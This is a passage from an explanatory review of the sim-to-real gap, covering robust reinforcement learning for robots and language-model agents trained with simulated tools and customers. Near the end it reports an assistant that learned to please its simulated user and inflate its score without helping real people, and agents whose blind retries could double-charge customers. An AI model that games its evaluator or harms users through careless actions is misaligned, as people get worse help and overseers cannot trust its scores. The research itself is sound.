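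Another difficulty, according to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is that a zero-sum adversary's best disturbance is almost always the largest one allowed. The protagonist then trains mainly against extreme disturbances, which may be too hard for it early on. The paper gives the adversary a second, cooperative reward so that the disturbances start mild and grow stronger as the protagonist improves.

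Pinto and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks and trained 50 policies for each, from different random starting points. They report that these policies coped better with changed masses and friction than policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. Their policies also earned more reward on average in the undisturbed environment on four of the five tasks. The fifth, balancing a pole, was easy for both methods. No robust policy can beat the best possible policy for the undisturbed environment, so ordinary training must have fallen short of that optimum, and the adversary must have improved learning. This complicates the claim about robustness, because a policy that walks better on normal ground will probably also walk better on slippery ground. And since the comparison policies trained without any disturbances, the results don't show whether an adversary helps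 more than random disturbances would.

### Twenty algorithms on the same tests

In the main test of *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under the same conditions, on simulated tasks in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. After training, they changed gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction and other properties in 220 ways. Half of these settings were for online methods, which learn by interacting with the simulator, and half for offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and ran every finished policy for 20 episodes per setting. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to a policy that acts at random, and 100 to a strong reference such as an expert.

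The settings fall into four levels by how far they depart from training. For the walking and hopping robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 per cent and the most severe by 40 per cent. Robust training helped at every level but least at the most severe, where robust methods scored 5.1 points more than standard ones, compared with 10.3 points more at the mildest. Both groups scored lower at the most severe level than at the mildest.

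Even these figures overstate what robustness contributes, because each robust method is a modification of some standard algorithm, and some of those are much better than others. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each method with its own base algorithm, where the benchmark included it. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent intervals:

| Kind of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
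|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changes the simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, trains on futures from a learned model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

Most of the nearly ten-point advantage in the last row comes from a strong base algorithm. The online methods have a real gain of about six points. The row for methods that change the simulator averages domain randomization together with Pinto and colleagues' adversary, so it doesn't show which of the two works better.

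### Randomization against an adversary

A further test changed one thing at a time on the hopping robot. Among the online methods, domain randomization did best when the dynamics changed or commands arrived late. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies the policy's observations, did best when observations or actions were faulty, even though it was designed only for faulty observations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of shift a method targets does not reliably predict where it will do best.

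The win for randomization on dynamics fits the experience with robots, but the test favoured it. The randomized policy was trained with changes of up to 10 per cent in gravity, body shape and motor strength, and several of the dynamics tests changed motor strength by 20 per cent. In this benchmark, Pinto and colleagues' adversary could push the hopper's foot with at most 5 newtons, while the test included pushes of 60 newtons on the torso. The randomized policy also used SAC, a learning algorithm that generally did better on the walking and hopping tasks than PPO, which was used to train the adversarial policies. A fair comparison would use the same algorithm for both and let the adversary and the randomization cover a comparable range of conditions.

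ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, because Chen and colleagues kept the training length used by the method's inventors. Its network also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which lets it infer a persistent fault. Part of the gain may therefore come from memory and training time, as it did for OpenAI's robot hand, rather than from the adversary.

Real robots rarely have just one problem, so Chen and colleagues also combined several changes. They tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, which smooths its policy so that small observation errors matter less. Both fell below half their normal score on both tasks.

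On one of these tasks, the hopper was tested with changed friction, masses and motor strength, strong pushes, noisy torques and a delay of 8 or 16 milliseconds. The delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds, and the changes in dynamics cut it by even more. This is worrying, because masses and motor strength changed by less than 20 per cent. The other task, in which a simulated arm pushes an object, is less informative, because its changes are so large that a policy that fails may still be robust enough for any real arm. They follow the changes that Peng and colleagues used for the puck, but over far wider ranges. The mass of each arm link varied from 0.03 to 32 times its normal value, compared with 0.25 to 4 times in Peng and colleagues' work.

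In each of these tests, the "true" environment is the training simulator with different settings, not real hardware. The tests therefore cover only errors that a change of settings can represent. They leave out errors the simulator makes at every setting, such as treating contacts as perfectly rigid.

For one task, the researchers compared the size of the changes with measurements from a real robot. The task was to put a battery into a computer mouse, and the policy was a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The real robot had a delay of 83 milliseconds and a small error in its commands, which correspond to the second of the four levels. In simulation, the policy kept 95 per cent of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33 per cent under the strongest image blur. For a policy that depends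 on its cameras, training against errors in the dynamics may therefore miss the errors that reduce performance most.

### A drawer that opened at too high a cost

Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to pull open a drawer and counted how often its joints came too close to their limits. They tested the policies with friction, masses, damping and delays beyond the training ranges. A policy trained with domain randomization and one trained with a method called SPiDR both opened the drawer 99.6 per cent of the time. But the SPiDR policy stayed within the budget for joint-limit violations in 84 per cent of episodes, while the domain randomization policy exceeded it in every episode.

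The comparison is less damaging to randomization than it looks. The randomized policy was trained only to open the drawer, with no limit on how it used its joints, whereas SPiDR's training included the budget. A policy trained without a requirement should not be expected to meet it. SPiDR makes the fairer comparison on real robots, against a randomized policy trained with the same budget.

### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

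As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, separate safety from reward. Besides its reward, every step has a cost c(s,a), for example for hitting an obstacle. The policy must earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost C stays within a budget d. Domain randomization can include such a budget, but it only limits the average cost over the simulators. The real cost can be higher, and a relative of the simulation lemma limits by how much:

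real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1−γ)] × average distance between P_ξ and P*.

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, averaged over the simulators ξ and over the states and actions the policy visits in them. L measures how quickly the expected future cost changes between nearby states. If the right-hand side is within the budget, the real cost is too.

Nobody knows the distance to P*, so As and colleagues substitute the disagreement between simulators. At each training step they feed the same state and action to several randomly drawn simulators and compute the variance v(s,a) of the predicted next states. Training then uses the cost

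c(s,a) + λ v(s,a),

where λ sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose the predicted positions of a car have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre when it drives slowly and 5 centimetres when it drives fast. The variance is then 25 times as high at the higher speed, so the policy has a strong reason to slow down. There is no opponent to train, and the rest of the training procedure stays as it was. As and colleagues found that eight or more simulators were enough, with little extra computing time.

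The method's theorem depends on familiar assumptions. The real dynamics must lie within a limited Kullback-Leibler divergence of the mixture of simulators, and the simulators' predictions must differ by some minimum amount everywhere. Given that minimum, a large enough λ covers any bounded error, but the required size depends on the unknown mismatch, so choosing λ is much like choosing the radius of an uncertainty set. If all the simulators share the same error, the variance among their predictions does not reveal it.

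As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and on a Unitree Go1, which had to follow speed commands without moving its joints into the outer quarter of their range. They ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained using domain randomization with the same budget kept to it in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it.

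SPiDR's extra caution did not reduce reward much. On the Go1, SPiDR and the randomized policies lost similar amounts of reward between simulation and reality. On the car, SPiDR earned more because the randomized policies drove too fast and often overshot the goal. The Go1 result held when the team switched to a different learning algorithm.

Two simpler remedies failed to keep the cost within the limit. In simulation, the team widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the randomized policies still exceeded the limit. On the real car, training with a stricter budget, even a budget of zero, lowered the cost but not enough. A stricter budget adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds it where the simulators' predictions differ.

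On the Go1 they also ran RAMU, an earlier robust method closely related to the robust Bellman equation. It generates variations of each next state and gives more weight to the bad ones when it updates its value estimates. RAMU's policies followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. As and colleagues suspect that RAMU failed because it trained in a single nominal simulator, and they note that it might do better with randomization added. They also used its default settings. Still, on this robot, pessimistic value estimates were not enough without training in varied simulators, and the policies that transferred safely were trained with both.

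These experiments are good because the main comparison changes only the penalty and takes place on hardware. But the transfer was not entirely "zero-shot", because the team used trials on the real robot to set λ. They started with a high value and lowered it until the cost was close to the budget. They point out that if the first value is high enough, even the first trial is safe, and the later ones only recover performance. However, a designer without real trials would have to keep the high value and accept a slower robot, or guess a lower value.

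### Searching for the failures of a finished controller

An adversary can also test a policy that somebody else has trained. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two controllers for ANYmal this way. One was a simple policy without cameras, and the other was a state-of-the-art controller that had been used on a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground environments.

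Their adversary can give a robot dangerous speed commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation, or push it. The researchers kept each disturbance within limits they knew from field work. They left the joint sensors alone, for instance, because modern ones have negligible errors.

They also abandoned the zero-sum game. A walking robot's reward depends mostly on how accurately it follows speed commands, so an adversary that minimises the reward may just make the robot walk at the wrong speed. Their adversary instead loses a point for every step that the robot stays up, and gains a small reward for tilting it, shaking it or driving its motors beyond their limits. Without further restrictions, the adversary learned to flip its disturbances between the two extremes, unlike real errors. A penalty on the weights of its network made its output smoother and closer to the slow drift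 of a real orientation estimate.

Shi and colleagues found that a sequence of small, well-timed disturbances could destabilise the state-of-the-art controller on flat ground, and they demonstrated this on the real robot. Their adversary could control forces only in simulation, so the attack on hardware worked through the robot's inputs. The result shows that neither this controller's extensive randomization in training nor its good performance underground is evidence that the worst case is harmless. However, a sequence of disturbances that an adversary times to the robot's every step may be very rare in nature, even if each disturbance is realistic.

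The failures can serve as training data. In a simulated example, a robot using the simple policy walked forward on flat ground while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis, but sideways in only one direction. The adversary learned to make the robot fall. The researchers then trained the policy further with these pushes included, and trained a new adversary that could push towards either side. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes in the direction the first adversary could not use.

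Training against an adversary fixes the weakness the adversary found but can leave the same weakness on the opposite side. Shi and colleagues recommend keeping ordinary randomization for part of the training, because too many attacks make the policy overcautious. They report that such training made controllers notably more robust, and that they confirmed this on the real robot. The adversary therefore improved policies that already had randomization, but it did not replace randomization.

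### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

A simulated benchmark can be useful even if every policy does worse on real robots, as long as the policy that does better in simulation usually does better in reality too. The correlation between simulated and real scores measures this. It is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

The correlation depends heavily on which policies one compares. Suppose a simulated score equals the real one plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. If the policies' real scores have a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is

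10 / √(10² + 5²) = 0.89.

If a designer keeps only the good policies, whose real scores have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between simulated and real scores drops to 0.37. A simulator that can separate good policies from bad ones can therefore be of little help in choosing among the good ones.

Simulated scores tracked real performance more closely in some of the earlier experiments than in others. For Peng and colleagues' four puck-pushing policies, the correlation between success in randomized simulations and on the real arm is 0.99, mainly because the policy trained without randomization did badly in both. For OpenAI's four block-turning policies, all tested on the same hand in 2019, the correlation between mean scores in simulation and on the hand is 0.72. With only four policies, a value that far from zero would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The policy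 with the highest simulated score also did best on the hand, but the one with the second-highest did worst. The simulated ranking was also partly wrong for the Minitaur, where extra sensor readings raised the simulated score and lowered the real one.

In both OpenAI experiments, the simulated test used random physics, which probably made it a better guide to real performance than a test in the nominal simulator. A policy that exploits one simulator can score very well there, but it loses that advantage when the parameters change. This is the best argument for benchmarks like the one by Chen and colleagues, although a five-point lead is informative only if the simulator's errors are smaller than that.

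Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real costs does not ensure that a policy meets a safety limit. Suppose the budget is 20 and the simulator underestimates every policy's cost by 10. It still ranks all policies correctly, but a policy with a real cost of 28 scores 18 in simulation and passes. The randomized policies on the race car and the Go1 failed this way, meeting the budget in simulation but exceeding it on the robot. A designer can correct such an error only by measuring the cost on hardware or by requiring a margin in simulation at least as large as the error.

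## Language-model agents trained in simulated tools and with simulated users

Software agents can also do well in simulation and fail in use. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by writing messages and calling tools, such as a search engine or a shop's order system. Suppose a customer asks one to cancel an order. The state includes the shop's database, the condition of its servers, the conversation so far and what the customer wants. An action is a tool call, such as a cancellation request, or a message to the customer. The kernel gives the probability of each possible response. A tool call may change the database and return a reply, while a message may lead to another message from the customer. The agent sees only text, so it cannot observe much of the state directly.

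Training on real tools and real people is slow and expensive, and a half-trained agent could cancel real orders. Developers therefore simulate both. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the tools work on a small database and return results immediately, and another language model plays the customer. Some simulators also replace the tools with a model. *GTM* (2025) trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate the output of more than 20,000 tools, and *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate the environment's responses during reinforcement learning.

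### Four kinds of gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose treating the failures of such agents as a sim-to-real problem. They define the gap as the performance drop and trace it to four sources:

| Gap | Example for a robot | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy or incomplete sensor readings | Typing errors, requests in other languages |
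| Action | Commands that take effect late or inexactly | Several tools with the same name |
| Transition | Wrong dynamics in the simulator | Timeouts, incomplete replies from tools |
| Reward | A reward that omits part of the real goal | Delays and fees that the score ignores |

They argue that researchers who test agents are rediscovering these gaps one by one, and should borrow remedies from robotics such as domain randomization.

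The paper sets out an agenda and has no new experiment on the transition gap. Its worked example uses error rates from an earlier study of tool calls in several languages. When requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its parameters in Chinese when the tool accepts only English. The tool still responds to each call as before, so the gap is in observation, not in the kernel. How well a model knows the language doesn't fully explain the errors, since GPT-5 made fewer in Igbo (20 per cent) than in Chinese.

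### Tools that fail

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the transition gap in 21 models, using 199 short tasks. In one set of tests, the program intercepts the model's first tool call and returns an error, such as a timeout, a refused login or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. It then scores the model's next attempt. These tool errors lowered success by about 30 percentage points on average, while typos and rephrased requests lowered it by less than 5. Larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points, while Qwen3-8B lost 29.3.

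Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered performance the most, by about 40 points. The benchmark classifies them as a reward gap because the descriptions mention price and speed. But the scoring stays the same and only the text the model reads changes, so one could equally call this an observation gap.

The team then applied domain randomization to a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 4,000 tasks with altered requests, tool lists and descriptions, but never with an error from a tool. Subtracting the published drops from the scores without errors gives these success rates for different versions of the model:

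| Training | No tool errors | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues compare the last two rows and report that randomization closed about 27 per cent of the transition gap without any practice on tool errors. However, the first row shows that training on clean tasks had made the model worse at handling errors, so about half of the improvement only reversed that decline. The second row gives the clearest evidence of the risk of clean simulators, because a model that had only imitated error-free examples almost never recovered from an error.

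The improvement came mainly from persistence. In 1,194 tests with tool errors, the model gave up without another call about 240 times, down from 380, while the number of wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The scoring favours persistence because it treats every error as temporary, whereas in a real system, retrying a refused login usually fails.

If failures are purely random, an agent that blindly retries will look robust. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also blocks some tools for an entire task, like the floor that stayed slippery for a whole episode. The agent has to infer the block from repeated failures, then switch to another tool or, if no other tool would work, hand the task to a person.

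In the main test, each call had only a 60 per cent chance of a normal response, with a limit on the number of random failures per task. Seven models attempted ten groups of customer-service and programming-interface tasks. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 points. This test is deliberately harsh, but *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) also reports a noticeable loss when the simulator rejects only one call in ten. At that rate, a task with 20 calls has an 88 per cent chance of at least one failure.

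They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 937 retail tasks with failures, and tested it on 402 others. Some versions also received recovery notes, a text that lists alternative tools, rules for retrying, and how often tasks had succeeded after each kind of failure:

| Version | No failures | With failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Trained on failures | 64.5% | 26.4% |
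| Original model with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained on failures, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training alone recovered only 6.3 of the 44.2 points lost, and gained less on other kinds of task (2.7 points on airline bookings and 1.5 on a separate test of function calls). The notes helped more, but the program updated them after every task based on whether the benchmark had marked the task as successful, and a deployed agent often gets no such feedback.

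In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models with simulated customers who were vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and with tools that returned errors or false information. They increased the noise whenever the success rate with noise came within 5 points of the rate without it, much as automatic domain randomization widened its ranges for OpenAI's robot hand. On six groups of noisy tasks, this training beat the same learning algorithm without noise by an average of 3.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Another language model played the customer in these tests too.

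### Real tools and the danger of retrying

None of these three training experiments tested its agents on live tools. But according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the MCP-Atlas benchmark does run agents against servers in everyday use, which impose real rate limits and return data in unexpected formats. Until someone tests agents trained on simulated failures against servers like these, the gains show only that training on some simulated failures helps with other simulated failures.

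The gains also may not carry over because simulated failures can differ from real ones, and training on the wrong failures can make an agent more harmful. In *Bench2Robust*, a call that returns an error message has not changed the database, so retrying is always safe. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) point out in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that a real request can time out after the server has received it. If 2 per cent of payments time out and half of those have already gone through, an agent that always retries will charge about one customer in a hundred twice, although it never did so in training.

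The proposed remedy is a program between the agent and the tool. Before retrying a request, the program checks whether the first attempt took effect. It also gives each request a unique label so that the server can recognise a duplicate. It was tested only in simulation, but it addresses the cause directly and doesn't require retraining the model.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Experiments with people give better evidence of a gap between simulation and reality. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and with the most favourable one it reached 77.8 per cent, about 14 points higher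 than with people.

The simulated customers were too easy to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and complained less when something went wrong. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) attributes such cooperative behaviour to the models' training as assistants.

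The study also found a reward gap between τ-bench's scores and people's judgments. τ-bench scores a task by comparing the final database with the expected one. Of the conversations it scored as failures, people judged 70.6 per cent to be successful, and of those it scored as successes, they judged a third to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Simulated users can give roughly the right average success rate while underestimating an agent on some tasks and overestimating it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, with an average of 50. With participants in the United States, the average was close to that, at 45.2 per cent. But with these participants the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on the tasks it had always failed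 in simulation, and only 39 per cent of the time on those with a simulated rate of 60 per cent. Some of this discrepancy comes from selecting tasks by their simulated rates, each of which was based on five runs. An agent with a true success rate of 30 per cent on a task has a 17 per cent chance of failing all five.

The agent also succeeded in more tasks with speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent), so a single simulated customer cannot match both groups. When only the model playing the customer changed, the agent's score on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent, a difference larger than many of the gains from robust training.

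### Training with simulated users and testing with people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, carried out the experiment that is missing for tools. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Some users were a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had written to chatbots. The team compared each trained assistant with the untrained one on WildBench, where AI judges score replies in real conversations, and tested two of them with people who wanted help with a piece of writing. The study had 283 participants, and the table shows how often each trained assistant won:

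| Simulated user in training | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening messages | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing model, random personalities | 61.3% | – |
| Model trained on real messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The first assistant's score with its own simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked it no better than the untrained version, because it had learned to please the simulator. The last assistant had a real but modest advantage with people, with a 95 per cent interval of 54.3 to 61.8 per cent.

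Giving simulated users random personalities is the closest method here to domain randomization. Assistants trained this way beat those trained with plain role-play, but did no better in direct competition than those trained with real opening messages. Fitting the simulated user to real data helped more than either method. Using a larger model for the role-play brought no clear gain, but a larger model trained on real messages raised the WildBench figure to 75 per cent. Real data had similarly improved ANYmal's motor model.

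The real data must also suit the task. In the comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, a user model trained on real chatbot messages resembled τ-bench's human customers less than the best role-playing model did, probably because it was poor at following the complicated instructions for each role.

### Where the comparison with robots weakens

An engineer who is unsure of a robot's friction can randomize it over a range that almost certainly contains the true value. Tool failures and human behaviour can't be reduced to a few numbers in this way, so designers collect types of failure instead, and even a long list may omit the next one. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues measured how far training on some types carries over to another. Their model chose correctly among tools with misleading descriptions 18.8 per cent of the time after clean training, 23.0 per cent after training on other kinds of alteration,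 and 30.3 per cent when training included misleading descriptions. Training on other kinds of alteration therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement gained by including misleading descriptions.

Distances between kernels are also hard to define over text. If a simulator always returns "Order cancelled" and the real tool always returns "The order has been cancelled", the total variation distance is 1, just as it was when the robot's foot landed a harmless millimetre off. Measures of shared wording have the opposite problem, because the distance between "payment accepted" and "payment not accepted" is small when they differ by only one word.

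*MCP-Persona* (2026) measures how often simulated tools agree with the real server of Lark, a workplace application, on whether a call succeeds, and how similar their wording is. Across 50 recorded calls, tools that a language model had programmed from the documentation agreed with the server about success 58 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Tools programmed from recorded calls, including deliberately faulty ones, agreed 94 per cent of the time, and their wording was also much closer to the server's. But if each call independently has a 94 per cent chance of agreement, a task with 20 calls has only a 29 per cent chance of agreement on every call.

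People also react to the agent. The model accounts for this within one conversation, since the kernel already makes the customer's reply depend on the agent's message. But people also learn between conversations. If an agent gives a refund to everyone who complains twice, more customers will complain twice, so P* changes with the policy. One could enlarge the state to include customers' habits, as with a robot's battery charge, but nobody has equations for how those habits change. Recordings of conversations with an old agent may therefore poorly predict how people will treat a new one. Suh and colleagues used real messages from conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and they suggest retraining the simulated user repeatedly as the assistant changes.
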